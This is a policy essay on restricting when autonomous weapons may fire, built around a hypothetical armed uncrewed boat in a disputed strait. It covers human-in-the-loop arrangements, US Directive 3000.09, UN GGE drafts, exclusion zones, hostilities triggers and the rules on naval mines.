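# Limits on autonomous weapons in crisis areas, near nuclear forces and in peacetime

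## What it means to limit a weapon's authority to fire

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without intervention by a human operator. International talks on these weapons have dealt mostly with their use in war, including whether their attacks can spare civilians. A separate group of proposals concerns when and where a state should let such weapons fire at all. A state might keep them from firing on their own in a border zone, near a rival's nuclear forces, or at any time before fighting has begun. These proposals limit engagement authority, which is permission to fire at a target, whether a person holds it or has delegated it in advance to a machine.

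No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The UN talks on them take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the convention's 128 member states could not agree in November 2026 on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. For now, any limit beyond existing law has to come from a state's own policy or from an arrangement with its rivals.

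### An armed boat in a disputed strait

Suppose an armed uncrewed boat patrols a strait claimed by two states that are at peace. A foreign vessel two nautical miles away turns toward the boat and closes at 40 knots, so it will arrive in three minutes. At half a mile, 45 seconds remain. The vessel might be a naval craft asserting its state's claim, a fishing boat with a militia crew, a smuggler, or a boat full of explosives. The uncrewed boat has a gun and software that can classify the vessel, aim and fire. Who may decide to fire?

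The case is invented, but most of its parts exist. In October 2023, *Navy ‘tracks’ Iranian ships with unmanned systems in Strait of Hormuz* (Correll, 2023) reported that American uncrewed systems had followed Iranian vessels through the strait. That June, an American destroyer and a British frigate had responded there after Iranian boats harassed a ship, according to *US Navy says Iran boats ‘harassed’ ship in Strait of Hormuz* (Gambrell, 2023). *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (Sampson, 2026) describes an exercise in which autonomous boats helped to escort a US Army vessel. By October 2026, a US Navy drone boat was on its first deployment, according to *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026). The Navy's uses for uncrewed vessels now range from mine clearance to combat strikes, according to *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (Lyons-Burt,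 2026).

On a crewed patrol boat, the captain would decide under rules of engagement, which are a state's orders to its forces on when, where and how they may use force. These rules commonly let a commander respond to a hostile act, meaning an attack, or to hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force that the commander infers from behaviour. If nobody is aboard, either someone elsewhere applies the rules or engineers turn them into criteria that software can check. A rule against firing at anything beyond 500 metres is easy to code, but a rule to fire if the vessel means to attack is much harder, because a reckless captain and a suicide bomber can steer the same course for most of the three minutes.

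### Where the human decision sits

In the simplest arrangement, a person orders each shot. An operator ashore watches the boat's camera feed, picks out the approaching vessel and gives the command to fire. This is usually called having a human "in the loop". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy, calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, so long as an operator has selected the target. The operator may also select a specific group, such as one flotilla, but not a whole class of vessel.

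Even that can be unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches drones, with a commander's approval, at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the approval still covers each tank. The same problem would arise at sea if an operator approved an attack on four fast boats that then dispersed among fishing vessels.

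Under supervised autonomy, a weapon fires by itself unless a human operator, who is "on the loop", stops it. The Department of Defense requires that the design of such weapons let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. In the strait, the supervisor has at most three minutes to notice the approach, judge it and intervene, and less if the same person is watching several boats. Intervening also requires a working radio link, which jamming can cut. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that most uncrewed systems in use today, including surface vessels, need a continuous link to an operator. If the link is cut, the boat fires unsupervised unless its designers made it hold fire when it loses contact.

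In the remaining arrangement, a commander specifies an area, a period and a description of the target, then activates the boat and leaves it unsupervised. A human still made the decision to allow the shot, but did so hours earlier, without knowing about this vessel. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE), counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

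A binding limit has to specify which of these arrangements it requires, because phrases like "human control" do not show which one a state means. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the US directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that need no further intervention after activation, and it sets out a procedure for approving them. The official's statement is consistent with the directive only if the loop includes the person who activated the weapon. Turkey took a similar position at the United Nations in September 2026, saying that references to human judgement and control should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

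American policy normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vessels against "materiel" targets, which broadly means equipment rather than people. The armed boat could therefore skip the senior review if it fired only to protect itself and a supervisor could veto its fire, though it would still need the ordinary approvals. The matching exemption for crewed ships covers only attacks that are time-critical or threaten to overwhelm the defences, a condition that doesn't apply to uncrewed vessels.

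None of this permits firing in the strait. Operators must still follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, and the directive has no separate rule for peacetime. Any American peacetime limit on the boat would most likely be in the rules of engagement, which states seldom publish in full. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the policy on 5 June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and CSIS gives the deadline as 90 days. As of early December, no replacement appears to be public.

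CSIS wants the new definition to cover targeting software as well as the drones and munitions that carry out the strike. Suppose a state forbids the boat to choose its own targets but connects it to a command system ashore that chooses targets for it. The boat would then fire only on orders, but no human would have given them. A limit on engagement authority therefore has to cover the decision to fire, wherever in the network it is made.

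### Peacetime law and the law of armed conflict

The law that applies to the shot depends on whether an armed conflict exists. International humanitarian law governs the use of force in armed conflict and requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain, and take precautions. Under these rules, an enemy warship's status makes it a lawful target even when it isn't threatening anyone.

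In wartime, then, the main question is how to identify the boat, and some targets are easier to identify than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as warships, tanks and missiles. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a bus, which may carry soldiers for a while and be purely civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. A fishing boat with a militia crew presents the same problem, but a frigate mostly does not, because it is military by nature.

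Outside armed conflict, several other bodies of law apply together. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with self-defence against an armed attack as the main exception. The law of the sea gives foreign ships rights of passage, including through straits used for international navigation, and shields warships from enforcement by other states. The law of the air covers similar questions for aircraft. Human rights law protects the people on board and permits force only where absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion. The ICRC concludes that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would likely be incompatible with human rights law. The wording of that conclusion covers only weapons that target people directly, so it leaves out a boat whose software aims at hulls, even though the boat's bullets can also hit the crew.

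In war, correctly identifying the approaching vessel as a foreign warship would be enough to justify firing. That identification helps very little in peacetime, when a foreign warship may have every right to be there. The decision to fire then depends on whether the vessel is about to attack and whether anything short of gunfire would stop it. The boat could turn away, sound a warning or accept a collision. A target-recognition system that performs very well in war could be close to useless for judging whether an attack is coming and whether force is needed to stop it.

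The border between the two regimes is also unclear. On a widely held view, any use of armed force between two states starts an armed conflict, so the boat's first burst could change the law that governs its second. Human rights law also applies in wartime, though states dispute how far. The UN draft does not address most of this. The GGE on LAWS works within a treaty on weapons of war, and nearly all the rules in its December 2025 text are tests of compliance with humanitarian law. A state could satisfy them all and still have no rule for a boat that meets a foreign vessel in peacetime.

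### The kinds of limit

A state that wanted such a rule could write it in several ways. The figures in these sample orders are invented.

| Kind of limit | A sample order for the boat | What someone must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Inside the strait, fire only when a human orders the shot | The boat's true position |
| Political condition | Fire only on a human order until the government declares that hostilities have begun | Whether the declaration has been made and is genuine |
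| Distance from sensitive forces | Stay at least 20 nautical miles from the rival's missile-submarine base | Where those forces are |
| Fire mode | Keep the automatic setting off | The current setting, and who can change it |
| Duration, area and number of engagements | Fire without a human order for two hours at most, inside a marked box, and at one target only | The time, the position and the count so far |

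A limit by place is the easiest to put into software, since a boat that knows its position can check it against a chart. Unless the order says otherwise, the limit applies in war as well as in peace, which a navy that expects to fight for the strait may find intolerable. A political condition called a hostilities trigger answers that objection by keeping autonomous engagement authority off until a defined state of hostilities exists. But no sensor on the boat can detect a state of hostilities, so a person has to decide that it exists and signal the boat, perhaps when an enemy has just begun to jam the link.

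Limits by distance often take the form of a keep-out zone, a declared area or distance that specified systems may not enter. Such a zone restricts a system's presence as well as its fire. It works for a fixed base but works badly for a submarine on patrol, because the submarine's owner will not reveal where the zone is.

A limit on fire mode restricts how the weapon is set and can apply anywhere. In an automatic fire mode, a defence system engages every track that meets preset criteria, without an order for each shot. The limit can apply to some targets and not others. A navy might let a boat shoot down an incoming missile without a human order, because a missile in its final approach leaves little doubt about the threat and only seconds to respond, but still require a human order to fire on any vessel.

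The limits in the last row of the table are the most developed in international drafting. The GGE on LAWS lists types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements among the things states should limit, and adds a defined perimeter. The Department of Defense likewise requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break it off or seek further input from the operator. These limits cap the damage a weapon can do through malfunction or error. They are much weaker protection in the strait, where a boat with permission for a single engagement can still sink the foreign vessel. Between two states at peace, the first shot matters most, and limits by place and political condition can prohibit that shot altogether.

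States can combine these kinds of limits. An order for the boat might require a human command for every shot at a vessel in peacetime, allow supervised autonomy against missiles, and, once hostilities begin, also allow it against warships for two hours at a time. Under that order, the operator has three minutes to decide whether to fire on the approaching vessel. If the link fails during that time, the boat is allowed to manoeuvre but not to shoot, and its owner could lose it. That would be a serious loss, but less serious than losing a ship with a crew.

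### Limits on use and bans on possession

Every order in the table leaves the boat in the fleet, whereas a ban on possession would forbid a state to build, buy or keep the weapon. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS contains both kinds of rule. States are to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, except for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures. For all other autonomous weapons, the draft regulates use. The armed boat would probably fall into this second group, since a navy could use it lawfully against enemy warships in wartime. A state could lawfully own the boat and still be bound by a rule, either its own or one agreed with other states, against letting it fire by itself in the strait.

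Militaries already separate what a weapon can do from what they let it do. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, Just Security reports, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. Whether such a drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, noted that international forums had not agreed on a definition. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the description the GGE adopted in September is based on what a system is "capable of" doing. Under a capability test, the drone is still an autonomous weapon even when a human makes the final decision on each target.

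The Department of Defense also requires the senior review for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, even if its crews plan to use only the semi-autonomous mode, unless one of the exemptions applies. A limit on use instead accepts that the weapon has both modes and restricts which one its crews may use. The crew of the approaching vessel cannot see which mode is on.

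## Why limits might depend on place and political conditions

A navy might make its armed boat wait for a human order in a disputed strait but not in the open ocean, or in a crisis but not in a war. The weapon is the same in each case, so the argument for treating it differently has to come from the circumstances. It has four premises:

1. A wrongful shot, meaning one at a vessel that was not attacking, costs most in a crisis.
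2. Waiting for a human costs least before a war.
3. Machines can fire before political leaders have decided anything.
4. States will accept a partial limit more readily than a general ban.

### A wrongful shot in a crisis

An autonomous boat that fires on the wrong vessel in wartime may kill civilians or its own side's sailors, and in a crisis the same mistake can also start a war. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss this danger in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Forces in disputed areas often work under guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A human captain can interpret such guidance, but Horowitz and Scharre wrote that no AI system could. That claim is now out of date, because current AI models can interpret a broad instruction. But commanders still can't foresee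 every situation their boats will meet, and the other side can't tell whether a machine's shot was ordered or accidental.

One objection is that few major wars have begun with accidents, as Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, concedes in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). Uncrewed vehicles might make such wars rarer still. Shugart points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that losing a machine provokes less emotion than losing people, so states may be able to attack each other's drones and then step back. When a Russian fighter brought down an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the two countries did not go to war.

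The history is only partly reassuring, because a rare outcome can outweigh more common ones if it is bad enough. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, false radar returns helped persuade Americans that torpedo boats were attacking, and the United States escalated into direct war with North Vietnam. The calming effect of uncrewed losses also depends on who gets hit, and in the strait a wrongful shot by the uncrewed boat would hit a vessel with people on board.

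### Waiting for a human before a war

Before a war, almost none of the vessels that approach an uncrewed armed boat are attacking it, so waiting for an operator's decision usually does no harm. The radio link to the operator is also more likely to work, because heavy jamming tends to come with fighting.

However, a limit that lasts until war begins would still be in force when a surprise attack arrived, and the opening minutes of a war may be the worst time to wait. CNAS's 2024 report argues that in the missile age the side that attacks effectively first is likely to win at sea, and that a smaller navy could become the larger one within minutes by firing a surprise salvo. It adds that Chinese doctrine emphasises sudden attack.

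A state can reduce this risk by exempting fire at incoming missiles from the limit, and human commanders could still order any other shot. A first-strike advantage also makes a wrongful shot more dangerous, because a rival that thinks the war has started will want to launch its own missiles before it loses them. Which of the two risks grows more depends on how well each side's forces could survive a first strike. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is that its nuclear forces could retaliate after an attack, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI.

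### Fire before any decision

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer imagine two swarms of autonomous weapons deployed close together in a severe crisis. Each swarm's software has a split second to react to signs of attack, and may have to counter-attack or lose the swarm. If it mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, the shooting could start before anyone in either government knows there is a problem. Neither side could test the encounter beforehand.

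Some of the evidence comes from commerce. In 2011, the pricing algorithms of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In 2010, automated trading played an essential part in a stock-market crash, which ended after an exchange's "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Two rival navies have no equivalent authority that could halt a clash between them. During the Cold War, people caught false alarms of nuclear attack partly because the missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which left time to check.

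But human forces also act ahead of their governments. A local commander can fire in self-defence without calling the capital. CNAS's 2021 report acknowledges that leaders have never had perfect control, and cites the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled slowly. A machine might hold fire longer than a sailor would, since it has no crew to protect. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a "shoot-second" posture, in which autonomous systems fire only after someone fires on them. They argue that the result could be stable if every state adopted this posture.

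It would be stable only if the software could reliably detect when someone had fired on the boat, which it fails to do in the sun-glint scenario. A stricter version could require physical damage before the boat returned fire, but more boats would be lost. Human captains also make such mistakes, but they do not all make the same one, whereas a single flaw in software shared by a flotilla could make every boat fire at once.

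### A partial limit or a general ban

CNAS (2022) judged an absolute ban on military AI likely infeasible but saw potential for prohibiting or regulating specific uses. A limit on autonomous weapons in a single strait would require less of states than a global treaty. If two states patrol the strait, they could agree to the limit by themselves, or one could adopt it alone.

Altmann and Sauer doubt that this would be easier. They considered a deal among the leading military powers to curb escalation risks, and concluded that no state with autonomous weapons would accept the loss of capability. Such a deal would also leave the humanitarian and ethical objections unaddressed, so they prefer a comprehensive ban. According to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, 98 states have since backed binding rules, during the November 2026 conference.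 No proposal for an off-limits area has comparable support.

However, those 98 states could not get a negotiating mandate because the conference needed consensus. A limit on autonomous weapons in the strait needs agreement only from the states whose forces meet there. But major military powers have also been turning down voluntary measures. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of 85 countries signed the latest international declaration on responsible military AI. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that refused.

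The comparison with a general ban is also less relevant than it was in 2017. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) describes a joint appeal for bans and restrictions that stops short of a blanket ban. The practical alternative to a local limit is now a set of global rules covering some weapons and some uses. It is plausible that states would find the local limit easier to accept, but this claim has less evidence than the rest of the argument.

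### Comparing the two costs

The trade-off between a wrongful shot and a late one can be written as an inequality. Take a fixed period, such as a month of crisis, and let:

- *n* be the number of encounters between the boats and foreign vessels;
- *p* be the chance that a boat firing on its own makes a wrongful shot in any one encounter;
- *C* be the cost of that shot, including the risk that it starts a war;
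- *q* be the chance of a real attack during the period;
- *L* be the extra loss in that attack from waiting for a human.

Without the limit, the state can expect wrongful shots to cost it *n·p·C* on average. With the limit, it can expect to lose *q·L* by waiting. The limit pays when

*n·p·C > q·L*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 500 encounters, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a wrongful shot. Then *n·p* is 0.05, or roughly a 1-in-20 chance of at least one wrongful shot. If the chance of a real attack in the crisis, *q*, is 1%, the limit is worthwhile when 0.05*C* exceeds 0.01*L*, or when *C* is more than a fifth of *L*. In a war, where an attack is certain and *q* is 1, *C* must be more than 20 times *L*.

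If waiting would cost the navy a $50 million boat, the limit is justified in the crisis only if a wrongful shot would cost more than $10 million, and in the war only if it would cost more than $1 billion. The cost of sinking a foreign patrol vessel and its crew would easily exceed $10 million but would usually be less than $1 billion. *C* also tends to be smaller in wartime, since a wrongful shot can no longer start the war. Place mainly affects *n* and *p*, because a crowded strait brings more encounters and more fishing boats and militia craft that software could mistake for attackers.

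The first-strike objection is that *L* is much larger than the value of one boat. If waiting could cost $50 billion worth of ships, *C* must exceed $10 billion even in the crisis for the limit to be worthwhile. If a war would cost $1 trillion, a wrongful shot with a 1-in-50 chance of starting it has an expected cost of $20 billion, which is enough to justify the limit. At 1 in 200, the expected cost falls to $5 billion, which is too little. Nobody knows which of those odds is closer to the truth.

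People take wrongful shots too, so *p* should strictly be the machine's error rate minus the error rate of the operators who would otherwise decide. If the software errs less often than they do, *p* is negative and this calculation never favors the limit. A supporter would then have to argue that a machine's mistakes are more dangerous than a human's, perhaps because many boats could make the same one at once.

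Navies can count encounters from patrol logs, and exercises give them some idea of *L*, though the answer depends on the enemy. The other three quantities are much harder to measure:

- To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, a navy would need about 30,000 realistic encounters without a single wrongful shot, or 60 crises of the size in the example. Even then the rate could change, because a rival may provoke the boats on purpose to learn how they react.
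- *C* depends on how foreign leaders would respond to an event with few precedents.
- *q* depends on a rival's secret intentions. If *C* and *L* are equal in the example, the limit pays at a 1% chance of attack and fails at 10%, and it is doubtful that any intelligence service could reliably tell those apart.

Horowitz likewise finds too little evidence to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability. Much of the work relies on scenarios instead. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, for instance, Leys constructs five scenarios in which autonomous weapons might change the course of a crisis. According to Arms Control Today, a US Senate committee has proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may provide better data on *p*.

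### Proposals for off-limits areas

An anonymous reviewer of Altmann and Sauer's article suggested the deal that they rejected in 2017. It would have limited or even prevented encounters between autonomous weapons, "especially swarms", and put some targets, such as nuclear weapons, off limits. Altmann and Sauer named no places, but keeping swarms apart would in practice mean keeping them out of the same area.

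In a 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that nations "could agree to declare some geographic areas off-limits to autonomous systems". They offered the idea for study and did not advocate it. Possible areas include demilitarised zones, airliner routes, areas of overlapping territorial claims, and other countries' exclusive economic zones, where a coastal state controls the resources up to 200 nautical miles out. Because their wording covers all autonomous systems, the restriction would be much broader than a limit on engagement authority and would exclude an unarmed survey drone as well as an armed boat.

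The main difficulty they identified is that states often dispute who owns the most dangerous areas, and a government may fear that keeping forces out will weaken its claim or its freedom of navigation. They expected the idea to work best where both sides already agree that an area is in dispute and have arrangements to keep their forces from clashing, conditions that would exclude many of the places that need it most.

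CNAS's 2024 report recommended defining "potential exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems". This version covers armed vehicles, whether remotely controlled or autonomous. That makes compliance easier to check, because weapons are sometimes visible from outside, unlike a vehicle's operating mode. Shugart thought the United States and China were unlikely to agree on permanent zones, and suggested that either military could announce zones when tensions rose. He also warned that both sides might set such measures aside in a full-blown crisis. Under the 2024 report's proposals, either side could exempt its uncrewed systems from most of the rules at any time.

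Shugart tested his wider set of proposals in a tabletop exercise about a future crisis in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that in the exercise, an American carrier group supported the Philippines while both superpowers deployed large numbers of uncrewed vehicles. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused them or broke them. Shugart argued that the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. That reasoning applies poorly to exclusion zones, because a navy that disarms its boats in a disputed strait while its rival does not gives up a real capability.

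*Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI*, by the Vietnamese researcher Ngô Di Lân (Lowy Institute, 2025), proposes that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopt a regional agreement modeled on its nuclear-weapon-free zone. The agreement would require a human veto over any lethal action and a moratorium of at least three to five years on the riskiest deployments. It would take effect once a set number of states had ratified it, and members could invite outside powers to respect it. The veto is the weak point, because supervised autonomy already provides one and Ngô warns that autonomous weapons could leave people only seconds to intervene. Requiring a human order for each shot would offer more protection.

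In 2026, Horowitz renewed an older proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement, a forum in which militaries would share information about their deployments. Governments might also limit autonomous weapons without an agreement. Harvard's Belfer Center expects that if China blockaded Taiwan, the risk of escalation would lead American policymakers to confine autonomous systems to missions such as gathering intelligence or laying advanced smart mines. This limit would depend on political conditions, but it would have a large exception, because a smart mine can itself be a weapon that chooses when to attack.

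## Authority to fire that begins only with hostilities

Waiting for a human decision is usually least harmful before a war, so a state could adopt a limit that ends when fighting starts. Under such a hostilities trigger, an armed boat could patrol a disputed strait and give warnings, but a person would have to order every shot until hostilities began. The limit's effect depends on which event the state treats as the start of hostilities.

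### Choosing the event

A declaration of war is the easiest event to recognise. Hague Convention III of 1907 required its parties to issue a declaration of war that gave reasons, or an ultimatum threatening war, before they opened hostilities. Few governments have declared war since 1945, and the United States last did so in 1942. Boats authorised to fire only after a declaration could not have fired at any point in the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq.

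An order from a political leader is more practical. A responsible person gives it at a definite time, and it can apply to a single strait. American policy on drone strikes has used a comparable political label, "area of active hostilities", for places where wartime rules replace stricter ones. But a leader can give the order whenever it seems useful, including at the height of a crisis that the limit was supposed to calm. Unless the state also specifies what must happen before the leader may give the order, a rival has little reason to find the limit reassuring.

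A first attack by the other side is the only one of these events that a machine might detect for itself. If the rule means an attack on the boat, it resembles the "shoot-second" posture that Horowitz and Scharre suggested, and a clash with one smuggler would allow that boat to fire. If it means an attack on the state's forces anywhere, it comes closer to the start of a war, but a single false report could allow every boat in the fleet to fire.

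The remaining option is for authority to fire to begin when an armed conflict exists in the legal sense. This is attractive because the law on targets changes at the same point.

### When an armed conflict begins in law

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to declared wars and to any other armed conflict between states, even if one of them denies that a state of war exists. Whether there is an armed conflict therefore depends on the facts, whatever the governments call it. The conventions do not define "armed conflict", but in 1995, in the Duško Tadić case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that one exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. For fighting between a government and an organised armed group, the tribunal required protracted violence.

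Lawyers still disagree about whether one exchange of fire between two states is enough to start an armed conflict. The ICRC thinks it is, because the first sailor either side captures needs prisoner-of-war protection. The Pentagon's law of war manual likewise counts hostile action between two armed forces, regardless of how long or intense it is. But an International Law Association committee reviewed state practice since 1945 and concluded in a 2010 report that an armed conflict requires fighting of some intensity, partly because governments had often treated border clashes and naval incidents as something less than armed conflict.

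The low threshold makes sense for protecting prisoners but is dangerous as a trigger for autonomous fire. A burst of fire from one nervous patrol crew would create an armed conflict and so permit a whole flotilla to fire without human orders. The higher threshold would keep the boats from firing on their own during a skirmish. But nobody at sea can tell when fighting has become intense enough, and in Tadić the court classified the fighting more than three years after it took place.

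The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the conventions excludes force from what counts as starting an armed conflict if it results from a mistake and the state concerned does not endorse it. If the uncrewed boat malfunctioned and sank a foreign vessel, there might therefore be no armed conflict. The other navy could not know that in the first few minutes, and its own boats might already have switched on.

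### Sea mines as a precedent

Navies faced a version of this problem long before they had software, because a sea mine explodes without anyone deciding to fire it at that moment. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the two sides laid thousands of mines around eastern Russian ports, and these mines damaged merchant ships during and after the war. According to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of an expert workshop, the dominant naval powers then wanted a ban, especially on unanchored mines. Emerging naval powers refused to give up a weapon that could slow a pursuing fleet or enforce a blockade. The compromise was Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which is still the only treaty on naval mines.

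Under the convention, whose text the U.S. State Department publishes, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and an anchored one as soon as it breaks loose. Belligerents must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping, and if they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. A neutral state that mines its own coast must announce this in advance. After the war, the parties must do their utmost to remove the mines they laid.

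These rules limit how long a mine stays dangerous and require warnings, but none of them requires a mine to stay inactive until war begins. The convention also applies only if every belligerent is a party to it. Steven Haines's article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and that it covers only contact mines, whereas modern mines often react to a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure. The convention has instead had influence through customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed. Compliance with that law is uneven. Pedrozo (2024), in *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict*, describes mines, reportedly laid by Russia off Ukrainian ports, that apparently broke their moorings and drifted through Black Sea shipping lanes.

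A real hostilities condition appears in the rules for laying mines in peacetime. The *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, which the U.S. Marine Corps (2022) issues jointly with the Navy and the Coast Guard, distinguishes two classes. An armed mine detonates once its preset parameters are satisfied, if it has any. A controllable mine has no destructive capability until it receives an arming order. The American peacetime rules for the two differ sharply:

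| Where the mine lies | Armed mine | Controllable mine |
|---|---|---|
| The state's own internal waters | Allowed without notice | Allowed without notice |
| Its own territorial sea | Allowed if national security requires it, with public notice, until the threat ends | Allowed without notice |
| Another state's waters | Only with that state's consent | Only with that state's consent |
| International straits | Forbidden | Unsettled |
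| International waters | Forbidden before an armed conflict, except in pressing self-defence | Allowed if it does not unreasonably interfere with other uses of the sea |

A navy that relies on the self-defence exception must announce where the mines are, keep forces on the scene to warn ships, and remove or disarm the mines once the danger has passed. Not all states accept the American reading. Chatham House records disagreement over the exception, and some governments hold that nobody may lay even controllable mines in international waters in peacetime.

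The duty to warn has firmer support. After two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. The court cited "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war".

The armed boat is comparable to a controllable mine until its autonomy is switched on, when it becomes comparable to an armed mine. American forces may not lay an armed mine in an international strait in peacetime, but no equivalent rule stops them from sending in a boat that can fire by itself. One reason for the difference is that a boat, unlike a hidden mine, is visible and can hail an approaching vessel. A navy might also cite its boat's ability to tell a warship from a fishing boat, though the handbook recognises that some modern mines are highly selective and still classes them as armed if they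 can go off without a further order.

The mine rules are a strong precedent for the mechanism because they show that navies can build a weapon that stays inactive until it receives an order, and can accept a rule requiring this. They are weaker evidence that states would accept such a rule to prevent accidental war, because the main purpose of the mine rules is to keep the sea open to shipping.

### The American directive and its revision

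American policy on autonomy has no such condition. The Defense Department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes mines, and its main safeguard for the weapons it covers is a senior review. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. In a second review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research, and the officials judge demonstrated performance instead of plans. A weapon whose mission, targets or operating environment later changes substantially needs a new review.

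There are exemptions for supervised weapons that defend vessels or staffed bases, for purely semi-autonomous weapons and for weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

None of these provisions depends on whether a war is under way, though a commander could use the rules of engagement to keep autonomy off before hostilities. An approaching war might activate only one provision, which loosens the policy by letting the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Legislative text in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary of defense to give notice of such waivers.

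Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 to rewrite the policy, also calls for an annual review. The 90-day deadline for the rewrite passed on 3 September, and in early December the 2023 text was still the latest publicly available. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and "operational authorities". A hostilities trigger would fit that description, but the memorandum does not call for one, and it also directs agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

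A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to a rushed revision. He warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents, and that the United States could lose access to bases in allied countries as a result. The warning applies especially to a first-attack trigger, because a third party that wanted a war could stage the attack that allows the boats to fire.

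The Pentagon is reorganising its forces around these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### Policing and border control

The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not govern police forces or civilian border agencies. For them, a rule that allowed autonomous weapons to fire only once armed conflict had begun would amount to a ban, since they normally work outside armed conflict.

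For weapons that target people, the ICRC reaches a similar result through human rights law. Under that law, force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the state must take precautions and answer for what its officers do. An autonomous weapon fires when something matches a target profile, such as an adult entering a marked area at night. In war, such a profile may pick out enemy soldiers, but in policing someone has to judge that this particular person threatens a life now and that a warning, a retreat or an arrest would not end the threat.

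Software may eventually make this judgement better than a frightened officer does, especially as AI models get better at interpreting behaviour. That would weaken the argument from necessity, but it would not settle who is responsible for a wrongful killing. The ICRC says only that such use would "likely" be unlawful, and gives this as a reason not to develop the weapons, since a state that has them for war may later use them against its own population.

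It therefore calls for a ban "in all circumstances" on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The wording follows the standard definition of an anti-personnel landmine. The ban would cover a fixed gun that fires at people crossing a border, but probably not a boat that aims at other vessels' hulls.

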